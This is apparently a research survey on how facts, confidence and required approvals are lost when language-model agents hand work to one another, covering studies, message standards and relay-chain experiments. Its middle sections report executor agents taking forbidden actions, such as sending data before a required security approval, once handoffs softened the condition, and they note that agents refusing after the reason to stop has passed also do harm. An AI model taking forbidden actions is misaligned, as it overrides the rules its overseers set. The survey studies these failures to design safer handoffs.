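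A range for a quantity has a clear meaning. If an agent says it is 90% sure that a repair will take 20 to 40 minutes, about nine in ten such ranges should contain the true time. For a yes-or-no claim, "60%, but perhaps 40% to 80%" means that further evidence could move the estimate a long way. This makes no difference if agent B must decide immediately, because the expected gain from rebuilding the cache depends only on the 60%. But if agent B can investigate first, the range shows that a new finding could push the probability past 75%. The receiver can misread a range if the sender doesn't explain what it covers. The experiments above tested single figures and wording, so they give little guidance on how agents read ranges.

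If the receiver knows why the sender is unsure, it can use that reason to decide what to do next. Agent A could write, "A slow database would produce the same pattern, and I haven't bypassed the cache to check." If agent B knew only the 60%, it would leave the cache alone and gain nothing. If it also knew about the check, it could bypass the cache for a minute and rebuild it only if the errors stopped. Assuming the check is conclusive, the expected gain is $600 minus the cost of that minute. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* makes the same point about other kinds of doubt. An agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request, but search again if its search results are weak.

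Reasons for uncertainty take more space than a confidence score, and software can't compare them with a threshold. They may also be unreliable, since the reason a model gives may not be what made its answers vary. If an agent attaches a caveat to every claim, the receiver can't tell which caveats matter.

A confidence figure and a written reason each make up for much of the other's weakness, so a handoff form could have separate fields for the claim, the confidence, the main doubt and the check not yet run. The designer can test the confidence figures against past cases, and the software can block high-stakes actions when confidence is below a set threshold. The form should also let the agent mark its confidence as unknown, because in Fan and colleagues' mathematics test, the second agent handled a missing figure well but not a made-up one.

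## Passing on assumptions and conditions

Agent A's message about the server fault left out more than its confidence. Its diagnosis rested on things it took for granted, and there may also have been rules about what anyone could do next. A handoff can lose:

- *An assumption the sender could state.* Agent A assumed that the server's log was complete. It knew it was relying on this and could have written it down.
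- *An assumption the sender made without noticing.* The shop has three caches, and agent A took it for granted that the one it examined serves the failing pages. It never considered the question, so asking it to list its assumptions might not bring this one out.
- *A condition on action.* Suppose that nobody may clear the cache until the payments team confirms that it holds no unfinished orders.

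Unlike a doubtful assumption, which makes the diagnosis less certain, a condition applies however certain the diagnosis is. If agent A were 99% sure about the cache, agent B would still have to wait for the payments team, so even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can't replace the condition.

### Decisions that nobody writes down

Unnoticed assumptions do the most damage when agents build parts that have to fit together. Suppose agent A writes an online shop's product pages while agent B writes the checkout. Agent A stores prices in cents, so a $20 shirt is stored as 2000. Agent B reads prices as dollars, so the checkout charges $2,000. Both agents correctly report that their part is finished and passes its tests, but neither mentions the unit because neither saw it as a choice.

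Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses cases like this to argue against teams of agents. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines two subagents making a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. One misunderstands its job and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine the two.

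Yan argues that sending both subagents the original request wouldn't be enough, because the main agent has usually had a long conversation and run several tools before dividing the work, and any detail from these could affect what the request means. Yan therefore recommends passing on the full record of what earlier agents did. But two subagents working at the same time still can't see each other's choices. Because "actions carry implicit decisions", as Yan puts it, the bird and the background may each follow the request and still have clashing visual styles. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025) adds duplicated code and mismatched programming interfaces to the likely conflicts.

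Yan's solution is to have one agent do the whole job in sequence. If the job becomes too long for the agent's context, a separate model summarises the history, keeping the key details, events and decisions. Yan admits that this is hard to get right. It also brings back the original problem, because the summarising model must identify which decisions will matter later. The essay is based on engineering experience and gives no measurements.

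*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) partly revised the advice ten months later. Cognition now uses several agents on one job, but usually only one of them changes the code while the others search, advise or review. This keeps most of the implicit decisions in one context. Yan still considers having several agents write in parallel mostly impractical.

Cognition's review agent worked best when it shared no context with the agent that wrote the code, which seems to contradict the earlier advice to share everything. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of them are severe. A reviewer that starts from the code alone has to work out what the code assumes, and can question a choice that the writer took from a mistaken instruction. Yan also offers a simpler explanation, that models reason better with less text in front of them. Cognition sells the product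 and doesn't publish a comparison that would separate the two explanations. Still, it makes sense that an agent that hasn't inherited an assumption is more likely to notice it.

Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large job among other copies of Devin. In that role, it wrongly assumed that the copies could see what it saw, and the copies didn't report discoveries that would affect each other's work unless Cognition's engineers specifically arranged it. In the shop project, Agent A might likewise discover that the old checkout expected dollars and never tell the manager, because its task was only to build the product pages.

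### When a requirement becomes a remark

A handoff can weaken a condition on action, even though conditions should be easier to pass on than assumptions because somebody has already noticed them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents preserve such conditions. In one of its examples, the task is to send a summary to an outside company before a deadline. Policy requires a security review first, and a reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

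Sun and colleagues distinguish *semantic availability* (the information is still in the record) from *operational preservation* (it still limits what the next agent may do). In this case, the record still showed that approval was missing, but that no longer limited the action. Quizzing the agent on the facts wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would correctly answer that there was no approval. This is a kind of omission, because the message includes the fact but leaves out what the fact requires.

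Each task in the study had a request, a policy, an unmet condition and a short list of possible actions, some of them forbidden. The tasks involved restricted documents, exports of customer data, changes to audit logs and similar office work. A reviewer with all the information first identified the condition. A model then wrote a handoff, and a separate agent, the executor, chose an action. The executor saw the handoff, the goal and some notes, but not the full policy.

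The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The reviewer identified the condition correctly in every run, so any loss happened later. The researchers varied how the model wrote the handoff. They counted a condition as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, left it out or lost details needed to act on it. The table shows selected results, each based on 72 or 120 runs.

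| How the model wrote the handoff | Condition weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the condition on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened the record but kept its fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Brought in a similar case or an exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted the condition into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
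| Compressed the record over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Compression over several steps ("multi-hop compression") weakened nearly every condition but led to about half as many forbidden actions as deferring responsibility did. One possible reason is that nearly half of the compressed handoffs still named a safe alternative, which gave the executor something else to do. When the handoff deferred responsibility, the executor could receive an old note that looked like permission, along with a vague duty to check it.

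### The four-field record

Sun and colleagues represent a condition as z = (s, q, o, f). For the summary, the fields could read:

- *s*, stop status: do not send the summary yet;
- *q*, prerequisite: security approval for this summary;
- *o*, responsible party: the security team;
- *f*, fallback: ask for approval now.

The researchers tested the record on 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executor set-ups. The executors recognised the condition in 6.2% of cases and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. After the researchers inserted all four fields, the executors recognised the condition in 99.2% of cases and never chose a forbidden action.

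The stop status mattered most. When the researchers inserted the other three fields without it, the executors recognised the condition only 40.6% of the time and chose a forbidden action in 7.0% of cases. When the researchers left out any one of the other fields instead, recognition stayed above 90% and the executors chose no forbidden actions. In a separate test, the researchers added one field at a time to newly written handoffs and ran each version 64 times.

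| What the researchers added | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite | 73.4% |
| Responsible party | 21.9% |
| Fallback | 10.9% |
| Stop status | 0% |
| All four fields | 0% |

Adding the prerequisite alone barely helped. It told the executor which approval was missing, but not that it had to wait for it.

The experiment's instructions made this result more likely. The executor was to choose a safe alternative if the handoff contained an explicit stop, and not to treat caveats as reasons to stop. An executor with more cautious instructions might need an explicit stop status less. The fallback's effect is also hard to isolate, because adding it could change the handoff's recommended action.

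The other fields become more useful once the agent has stopped. An agent told only not to send the summary doesn't know what would allow it to continue or whom to ask. Sun and colleagues scored only the executor's immediate choice, so their results don't show how much these fields help an agent resume the work.

### Checking before acting

A designer can also change the executor's instructions instead of the handoff. With the same 64 handoffs, an instruction to check for visible authorisation reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. A stricter instruction reduced them to zero, as did showing the executor the result of a simulated permission lookup.

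The handoffs themselves were no better than before, and 95.3% still had a weakened condition. If another agent later read the same handoff without the extra instruction, it could make the mistake the executor had avoided. Someone who judged the team only by its final actions would miss the weakened conditions.

A team that handles costly or irreversible actions has good reason to use both remedies. Every later reader can see from the record what has to happen, and the check catches cases where the record is wrong. The check is stronger if the software looks for the permission where it was originally recorded and blocks the action until it finds it, because the outcome then doesn't depend on how any agent worded its message.

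### How far these results apply

The researchers told the models how to alter the handoffs, so the 76.7% figure shows how often deferring responsibility weakened a condition, not how often agents defer responsibility on their own. The 97.2% figure calls for even more caution because one model wrote all the simulated steps and the final handoff in a single response. Sun and colleagues also ran small tests in AutoGen and LangGraph, two common frameworks for building teams of agents, with eight runs per framework for each type of handoff. Multi-hop compression weakened all 16 conditions, and deferring responsibility weakened 11 of 16.

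Another test, with 48 runs for each type of handoff, included milder summaries. A light summary weakened the condition in 25% of runs but never led to a forbidden action. A handoff labeled "normal" weakened it in every run, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 54.2% of them. The handoffs differed in format, framing and number of simulated steps, so the test doesn't show which difference caused these results.

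The scoring relied partly on labels from the model that wrote the handoff. To check the scoring, the researchers gave 240 handoffs to five other models, which didn't know how each had been produced. By majority vote, these judges found that the condition had been weakened in 1.6% of the handoffs meant to preserve it and 90.4% of the others. Their judgments about the responsible party matched the original scoring only 65% of the time, so results for that field are less reliable.

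Results also varied widely between models. Across all types of handoff, including the undamaged ones, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with extended reasoning did so in 58.3% of runs. Extended reasoning didn't reliably help. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.4 weakened 2.9% of conditions without it and 17.6% with it.

The condition was still unmet in every task, so an executor that always refused to act would have scored perfectly. In real work, approvals arrive and policies change, and an agent that keeps refusing after the reason for stopping is gone also does harm. Sun and colleagues suggest adding cases in which the condition has changed, and recording what justified the change. Their current results support keeping conditions explicit but don't show how often explicit conditions would make agents stop unnecessarily.

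### Free text, forms and sources

Free text can express any assumption or condition, and it suits unusual ones that no form anticipates. But the writer has to remember to include them, and can easily soften a requirement while rewording it. A form reminds the writer what to include, and software can reject it if a field is empty. The shortened records that kept their fields in Sun and colleagues' experiment held up much better than the compressed ones, though the two kinds of handoff may have differed in other ways. (The next section covers how the format of a message affects the recall of facts.)

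People have long used such forms. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which hospitals had fewer medical errors after they introduced I-PASS, a fixed format for handing over patients between shifts. The outgoing doctor still has to notice what belongs in each field. Bishop and colleagues also explain why a list of facts isn't enough. A useful report mentions not just that a door is locked but that it blocks the next step and that the successor will soon need the key. Sun and colleagues' stop status likewise shows that a missing approval blocks the next step.

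Bishop and colleagues built a system that writes handover reports from two sources, a computer log of the task and a report by the worker who is leaving it. The system converts both into separate facts, matches them and marks any conflicts. It removes outdated facts and records where each remaining one came from. A language model then writes the report from these facts. With an ordinary summary, the reader can't tell whether a statement comes from the log, from the worker's memory or from a point where the two disagree.

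The researchers compared the reports with a language model's direct summaries of the same two sources, using 13 partly completed tasks from a controlled environment. Both methods preserved about the same amount of useful information by the researchers' estimate, but the structured system passed on substantially less misinformation. Nobody continued the tasks from these reports, so the study doesn't show that successors would have done better. The workers' own reports also contained a lot of strategic advice that didn't count towards the score, which is a reason to keep a free-text field even in a structured form.

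### Belief conditions in FIPA

An older approach put conditions on what the sender must believe. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, developed a message language for software agents long before agents ran on language models, and FIPA (2002) published its library of message types as a standard. Each type has a formal meaning. An agent may send "confirm", for example, only under the conditions that FIPA sets out for it. If agent A confirms a claim p to agent B, the precondition is

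B_A p ∧ B_A U_B p,

where B_A means "agent A believes" and U_B means "agent B is uncertain about". Agent A must believe the claim, and must also believe that agent B is unsure of it. It must intend agent B to come to believe the claim too. Whether agent B does so depends on how far it trusts agent A.

This makes explicit the sender's belief in the claim and its assumptions about the receiver, which an ordinary sentence leaves open. Under these rules, agent A couldn't properly confirm "The cache is the cause", because at 60% confidence it doesn't fully believe the claim. It would have to send a weaker one, such as "The cache is a likely cause".

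But nobody can enforce the rule by reading messages. Agent Communications Vault's *FIPA-ACL Specifications* explains that the conditions concern what the sender believes, so an outsider can't distinguish a proper message from a lie. Language models make this harder, because even their developers can only estimate what a model believes. A model could learn to write "confirm" in the right place without meeting any of the conditions. The source of a claim is easier to check. If agent A names the log and the time range it read, agent B can read the same entries.

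### Message fields in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a current standard for messages between agents from different companies. Google released it in April 2025, and the first stable version came out in March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). More than 150 organisations support it, and since August 2026 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body.

The standard has no dedicated message field for confidence, assumptions or sources. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a message has identifiers for itself, its task and its conversation, a role that shows which side sent it, and one or more parts, each containing text, a file, a link or structured data. A message can also refer to related tasks, which may help a reader trace a claim but doesn't show what evidence supports it. Artifacts, which hold a task's results, have a name, a description and parts, but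 no field for sources or confidence.

A designer can still send this information as structured data or in the metadata field, which accepts anything, but both sides must agree on what the entries mean. If one company's agents write "confidence" and another's look for "certainty", the figure arrives but the receiver doesn't use it, which is an uptake failure. The standard supports such agreements through *extensions*, published additions that an agent can list among its capabilities. If an agent marks an extension as required, its clients must understand it and follow its rules.

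Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a traceability extension that adds a log of an agent's actions. Agent B could have learned from such a log that agent A never bypassed the cache, even though agent A didn't say so.

The standard does have something close to a stop status. A task can enter the state INPUT_REQUIRED, in which the agent working on it waits for more input, or AUTH_REQUIRED, in which it waits for authentication. Software can read these states without interpreting prose. But they describe a task that has paused, while the payments team's condition applies to an action another agent might take later, so the condition still needs to be in the message.

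The lack of fields for evidence fits the standard's purpose. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents should be able to cooperate without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. Companies have good reason to want this because those details may be confidential. But agents that keep them private can't rely on Yan's remedy of sharing the full record, so their messages have to contain whatever the receiver needs.

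For the server fault, a designer could define an extension with fields like these:

| Field | Agent A's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cache is the cause |
| Source | Log of the product-page cache, 14:00 to 14:10 |
| Assumption | The log is complete |
| Check not run | Bypass the cache for a minute |
| Stop status | Do not clear the cache yet |
| Prerequisite | Confirmation that it holds no unfinished orders |
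| Responsible party | Payments team |
| Fallback | Ask the payments team now |

Agent A didn't notice that it was assuming it had examined the right cache, so the assumption isn't in the record. But the source field lists the product-page cache, and agent B can spot the mistake if it knows that the errors come from the checkout.

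## Sending information down a relay chain

Agent B may pass on what it read about the server fault to agent C, which then writes to agent D. Agent D has only what agent C wrote, so even small losses at each handoff could leave it with very little. How much survives depends heavily on what the agents are instructed to do with a message.

Psychologists have studied such chains in people, familiar as the game of telephone, since at least Frederic Bartlett's work in 1932. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) reviews versions that researchers ran with language models in 2024 and early 2025. Perez and colleagues described how repeated retelling draws texts toward common forms, and Mohamed and colleagues showed that chains of translations distort information. Most of these early experiments had no list of known facts to check the final message against.

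### A constant rate of loss

Suppose that a message contains many separate facts and that each agent passes on a share r of those it receives. If no agent can restore a fact that an earlier one dropped, the share left after n hops, or handoffs, is

Sₙ = r × Sₙ₋₁ = rⁿ.

If each agent passes on 90% of the facts it receives, 59% remain after five hops, compared with 95% if each agent passes on 99%. The half-life, meaning the number of hops after which half the facts are left, is ln(1/2) / ln r, where r is the fraction each agent passes on. It is about 7 hops at 90% and 69 hops at 99%.

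The model wrongly assumes that every fact is equally likely to survive and that the survival rate is the same at every hop.

### A hundred retellings of a news story

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. They marked 26 pieces of information in it, such as names, dates, amounts and quotations. An agent running Gemini 3.0 Flash received the article with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." The next agent received only that agent's message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 hops. The researchers ran 100 such chains.

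On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces (34%) survived all 100 hops. If the rate of loss had been constant, each agent would have kept 98.9% of the pieces it received (r = 0.34^(1/100)), and 81% would have remained after 20 hops. In fact, only about a third remained by then. Fitting the model to the first 20 hops makes it predict too much loss later. Each agent would keep 94.7%, and the average message after 100 hops would contain about 0.1 pieces instead of 8.8.

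The agents cut a lot of information early in the chain and then almost stopped, partly because some kinds of information survive being passed on much better than others.

| Kind of information | Left after 100 hops | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Place, organisation, money, quantities | 50% or more | Over 100 hops |
| Vote count, dates, people's names | 25–50% | 7–57 hops |
| Percentages, claims, durations, quotations, hedges | Under 25% | 1–3 hops |

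A better model gives each piece i its own survival rate:

Sₙ = (1/26) Σ rᵢⁿ.

The fragile pieces disappear quickly and leave the durable ones, so the overall loss slows down even if each piece's chance of being lost at each hop stays the same. Suppose nine pieces never disappeared and the other 17 had a half-life of three hops. Then about 35% would remain after both 20 and 100 hops, which is close to what Ghafouri and Ferrara observed.

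The messages also shrank to about 50 words. Nearly everything in a message that short may look important, which would also slow the loss. The averages don't show how much each explanation contributes.

Checking only whether the messages stayed on the article's general topic would have missed most of the damage. The final messages still scored about 0.78 for similarity of meaning to the original article, on a measure where identical texts score 1.

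Ghafouri and Ferrara then had an agent rewrite the last message for a human reader. The rewrite recovered essentially none of the lost information, as expected, since the agent had no other source. People who read the original article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for people who read the rewritten message. Almost no one in the second group knew how many jobs the project would create or which councilman had opposed it. But 88% of them knew what share of residents supported it, so the chains probably kept that percentage and dropped the other three facts the questions covered.

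### Hedges and overconfident claims

Hedges had a half-life of one hop. Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that chains cause "certainty inflation", in which tentative claims lose their qualifications by the end of the chain.

The evidence for this is thin. The researchers tracked only two hedges, and one of them, that the mayor "acknowledged concerns", is barely a hedge. The claims they tracked also had a half-life of one hop. If a claim disappears together with its hedge, the last reader never sees the claim and so isn't overconfident about it. To measure inflated confidence, the researchers would have had to count how often a claim survived without its hedge.

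Another of their experiments measured expressed certainty directly. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight that stated the same facts with very different degrees of confidence. The most hedged text called the link "speculative", and the most confident called it "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 (fully hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 hops, they had all converged near 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60.

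The four most hedged texts became more assertive, by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the five most assertive texts became less assertive, by 1.3 to 2.6 points. The drop in assertiveness may seem to contradict the idea that chains remove doubt, since the agents evidently added some.

The results are compatible if agents rewrite whatever they receive in their own usual tone. Rewriting would remove hedges from messages more cautious than that tone and make more confident messages sound less certain. Suppose one sender writes that the cache "might conceivably" be the cause and another that it is "beyond question" the cause. After enough rewriting, both messages may say that the cache is "a likely cause". Agent D would then trust the first diagnosis too much and the second too little. People's retellings similarly made reliable and unreliable forecasts sound alike. Toning down a message may help when the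 sender had no basis for its confidence, but it would also hide the justified certainty of an agent that had run the decisive check.

A faint trace of the original wording remained. Texts that started out assertive ended at 4.54 on average and those that started out hedged ended at 4.29, a difference so small that a reader could hardly use it. Yet whether the original was hedged or assertive, people found the rewritten text more credible and its level of confidence more appropriate.

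Chains on other subjects may not end at 4.4. Liu cites mathematical work on chains of learners predicting that content will drift toward what the learners already expect. A model that has learned a moderately favourable view of sweeteners might therefore bring every text on sweeteners back to that view. If training left the model certain about another subject, the chain could settle at a different value.

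### Competing viewpoints

Chains also lose disagreement. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed along texts that each presented three views on how much personal data organisations should be able to use. One view stressed the benefits, one the risks, and one the effect on public trust. After 100 hops, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, with most of the loss in the first 20 hops. All the original texts said that every option had costs, but only 59% of the final ones did.

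The researchers counted a view as present if the message contained at least two of its keywords, so they may have missed some paraphrases. But a separate model also judged that the texts had changed from descriptions of what different people think into something more like analytical schemes, with "pillars" or "dimensions" and numbered lists. The final texts rarely argued for one side, but they mostly no longer mentioned that people disagreed.

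How much of an argument survived also depended on what else was in the message. In texts with four arguments about a housing or campus-speech policy, the stronger arguments kept 25% of their key terms after 100 hops and the weaker ones kept 14%. This gap nearly disappeared when each argument was sent alone. For example, the environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its key terms when sent alone, but 14% when sent with the others.

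For this reason, agents diagnosing a fault may lose the second most likely explanation. "A slow database could also produce this pattern" may survive when sent in its own message, but an agent picking out the important parts would cut it if the message also made a more striking case against the cache.

### Six hops with nothing left out

Zeng found almost no loss in a different kind of chain. Each message was a work briefing containing twelve invented facts, such as who owns a ticket, which port a service uses, when a deadline falls and which actions are forbidden. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to write out the complete briefing again. After six hops, a separate copy of the model answered twelve questions from the final message alone, and a program checked the answers against the original facts.

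With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a capable 2026 model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. Zeng compared five:

- *free prose*, with no special instruction;
- *precise prose*, with an instruction to convey every fact and copy numbers, names and codes exactly;
- *JSON*, a text format with labelled fields, here always the same six, including people, constraints and prohibitions;
- *triples*, lines that each give a subject, a relation and an object;
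- *key-value lines*, each with a label of the agent's choosing and a value.

Precise prose kept every fact and used 143 tokens per message. JSON kept 99.8% and used 194. Key-value lines were the shortest, at 135 tokens, and kept 97.3%. The model also generated hidden reasoning before writing, averaging 574 tokens per JSON message and 139 per precise-prose message. Counting both reasoning and message, precise prose used about 63% fewer tokens than JSON.

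Most of the small loss occurred when the first agent converted the briefing into the assigned format. After that, key-value messages lost nothing measurable. Only free prose continued to lose information, by 0.4 percentage points over the remaining hops.

Real agents do other work between reading and writing, so Zeng also had each agent first explain which part of the briefing was most urgent. The handoffs became 24–53% longer, but recall changed by less than two points.

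### Weak models and message formats

The results were different when Zeng repeated the test with a weak model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is a small 2024 model that can run on an ordinary graphics card. The table gives the share of facts whose original wording was still in the message. The last column is calculated from the other two and gives the share of what it received that each later agent kept, on average.

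| Format | After 1 hop | After 6 hops | Kept per later hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | 94.7% | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| JSON | 84.2% | 80.0% | 99.0% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 95.9% |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Key-value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 96.1% |

These figures suggest a small change to the original model. If e is the share that survives the first rewriting and r the share that survives each later one, then

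Sₙ = e × rⁿ⁻¹.

Precise prose has the highest e and JSON has the highest r. A weak model struggles to sort a briefing into JSON fields, but once it has done so, the models after it can mostly copy the result. JSON should therefore outperform precise prose on a long enough chain. Extrapolating from Zeng's question-based scores, which cover six hops, puts the crossover at nine or ten.

Triples drifted about as badly as free prose, so structure alone doesn't explain JSON's advantage. Zeng suggests that JSON did better because its fixed set of fields gives each fact a stable place. But the experiment tested only one format with fixed fields, and the advantage may instead come from the model having seen a lot of JSON in training.

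A designer also can't rely on a format check to catch the loss. Only 1% of the weak model's JSON messages were invalid, and the rest were missing facts even though their syntax was correct.

Zeng recommends choosing the format to suit the weakest model in the chain. Zeng also suggests, as an untested idea, having a strong model write the first structured message for weaker ones to pass on. If all the models are capable, a sentence asking for every fact seems to work as well as a form, at least for facts that somebody has already identified.

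### Errors survive too

Zeng tested with the weak model whether a format that preserves facts also protects them from error. After the third hop, the software changed one name in the message, replacing a task's owner with someone who appeared nowhere in the briefing. It then continued both the altered and the unaltered chain for three more hops.

The agents passed on the wrong name about as reliably as the right one. The wrong name survived to the end in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format, compared with 86–100% for the right name in the unaltered chains.

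This isn't surprising, because nothing else in the briefing indicated who the owner was, so no reader could have spotted the mistake. Zeng acknowledges this and limits the conclusion to errors that the rest of the message can't reveal. An agent might notice a wrong deadline if the message also gave the start date and the length of the job. The experiment also didn't test whether a strong model would question a suspicious value.

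The false name didn't noticeably damage the other eleven facts, though for free prose the data can't rule out a loss of up to 13 points. The result could differ if other facts depended on the false one. If agent A names the wrong cache, every later instruction about that cache is wrong too, even if each agent copies it perfectly.

### Why the results differ

Chain length explains little of the gap between 34% and 97%. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran many more hops than Zeng, but half the hedges were gone after the first hop. In the example above, with nine durable pieces of information and 17 fragile ones, about half of the information would have disappeared by the sixth hop, whereas Zeng measured a loss of at most 2.7% at that hop.

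Model strength is also an unlikely explanation, at least for the strong models. Gemini 3.0 Flash should easily be able to copy a 195-word article. Even the far weaker Qwen model kept most of the article's facts for six hops when instructed to.

The instructions probably matter most. An agent told to share "the important parts" is allowed to leave things out, and the next agent applies the same instruction to what remains. Zeng's agents, by contrast, had to issue the complete briefing, so dropping a fact was a mistake.

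*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, repeated an earlier telephone game in which 15 agents were told to pass a message on "as accurately as possible". When the audit removed that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster. It also found no significant difference between agents given no such instruction and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible.

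The second comparison doesn't show that agents without instructions are as bad as deliberate distorters. The estimated difference between them was larger than the one the accuracy instruction made, but much less certain. The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, and measured only similarity of meaning, which can stay high while facts disappear. It is evidence that instructions matter, but not of how much they matter for current models.

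The content also differed. Zeng's briefings consisted almost entirely of names, numbers and rules, with no filler to cut. Names and numbers were also among the items more likely to survive in the news article. Zeng's test contained no hedges, attributed opinions or degrees of confidence, so the 97% recall of facts doesn't show whether a word like "probably" would have survived.

An instruction to copy numbers exactly should protect "60% confident" better than "probably", which is another reason to state confidence as a number. Neither experiment tested this. An easy test would be to add confidence levels and unfinished checks to Zeng's briefings and run both instructions on them.

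### Notes written from notes

Agents can copy a message in full only when none of them needs to condense it or add to it. Zeng cites work by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such collapses happen when the stages transform the content. Most agents do transform it. For example, agent B reads agent A's note, works on the database for an hour, and then has to fit both the note and its own results into one handoff.

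Liu's games with hidden rules test this situation. In one of the 56 games, the player sees dials, buttons and lamps, and has to discover that the lamps show how to set the dials. An agent given a 300-character statement of the rules wins almost every time, so the length limit doesn't prevent a good note.

Liu compared the chain of eight agents, linked only by notes of that length, with a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered them all. With each of six models, the chain learned less. By the eighth round, it played as well as the single agent did after about four. People may do better, since in an earlier experiment by Tessler and colleagues, chains of eight human players improved about as fast as individuals who could keep playing.

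Liu then varied what the agents could see. When each new agent received the full record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not in itself reduce performance. In another version, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the agent that wrote the note could consult the full record. In the games where performance had dropped most, this recovered 70–82% of the drop, although the weakest of the three models compared gained less. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the notes contained 47% of the rules, up from 24%.

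Most of the damage therefore came from summarising summaries. A note contains what its writer has worked out so far and leaves out observations that don't yet seem important. Suppose agent A sees errors begin at 14:02 on Monday and agent C sees them begin at 14:02 on Tuesday. The matching times point to a scheduled job, but agent C can't notice the match if agent A's note left out the time as a trivial detail.

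Liu asked writers to record their evidence, to revise the inherited note, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but these instructions barely changed the results. An agent can follow an instruction to copy the facts it recognises, but the instruction can't tell it which observation will matter three rounds later. Longer notes did help, because they had room for raw observations.

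The same problem can occur within a single agent. When its context fills up, the software replaces the history with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code build each new summary on the last one. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that agents dropped more of their task's rules as these summaries accumulated, although their task scores hardly changed. In records of real coding sessions, the summaries lost instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

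The remedy is to keep the full record and write every summary from it. This takes more work, since the agent has to reread the record each time, and has to read it in parts if it is too long for the context window.

### When later agents can see the evidence

In the chains described so far, every agent after the first depended on the message it received. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) studied chains in which each agent could also examine the main evidence itself.

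The agents judged whether voters should remove 32 Taiwanese officials in the 2025 recall campaigns. Every agent received background from Wikipedia and posts from the officials' Facebook pages. The first agent in each chain of three also saw ten social media comments, mostly in favour of removal. That agent passed its stance, its confidence and a short reason to the next agent.

The comments shifted the first agent's stance by 0.171 on a scale from −1 (strongly against removal) to +1 (strongly for it). The second agent's stance shifted by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, so 54% of the effect was lost after two handoffs. When all three agents saw the comments, the later agents shifted by 0.032 more on average.

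The power formula also applies to the first agent's influence. If each agent moves a fraction w of the way from the inherited stance to its own reading of the evidence, a fraction (1 − w)ⁿ of that influence remains after n handoffs. The second agent kept 61% of the shift, and the third kept 74% of what was left. Three agents are too few to tell whether the rate is constant or whether the influence would eventually vanish.

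The agents seemed to return to the evidence, not just become more neutral. When an agent inherited a stance that differed from the one it took on the evidence alone, it changed the inherited one 42% of the time, and it made larger changes when the two stances were further apart. It adopted the inherited stance more often when it came from a copy of the same model (76%) than from a different model (53%). The prompt encouraged independence by describing the earlier judgment as "for reference only", so agents with ordinary handoff instructions may defer more.

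In this experiment the fading was useful because it reduced the effect of a slanted set of comments. But the process doesn't distinguish bad influences from good ones. If the first agent had found a decisive document that the others couldn't see, they might have discounted its conclusion in the same way. The other agents returned to what their shared evidence implied, and part of that evidence came from the officials facing removal.

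Later agents' stances also depended on what the first agent forwarded. When the handoff contained the stance, confidence and reason, later agents ended up 0.097 away from the stance they took on the evidence alone. The difference was 0.067 with only the reason and 0.021 with only the stance and confidence, so numbers without a reason had little effect on agents that could form their own view.

Only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons restated a specific claim from the comments, and the agents whose reasons restated nothing still shifted by 0.147, so repetition doesn't explain the effect. Those agents' reasons were more negative in tone but contained no borrowed claim that a reader could check. Hsu and colleagues therefore recommend marking which parts of a handoff have a source. In the server case, agent D could then check the parts that cite the log against it and treat the rest as agent A's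 opinion.

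## Choosing between a chain, a hub and a full network

A designer can avoid some of the losses in a relay chain by changing which agents read each other's messages, but a hub and a full network have their own drawbacks.

### Hops, reading and errors

In a relay chain of twenty agents, the first and last are 19 hops apart, or n − 1 hops for n agents. If the agents all report to a hub instead, any two of them are two hops apart, regardless of how many agents there are. In a full network, every agent is one hop from every other.

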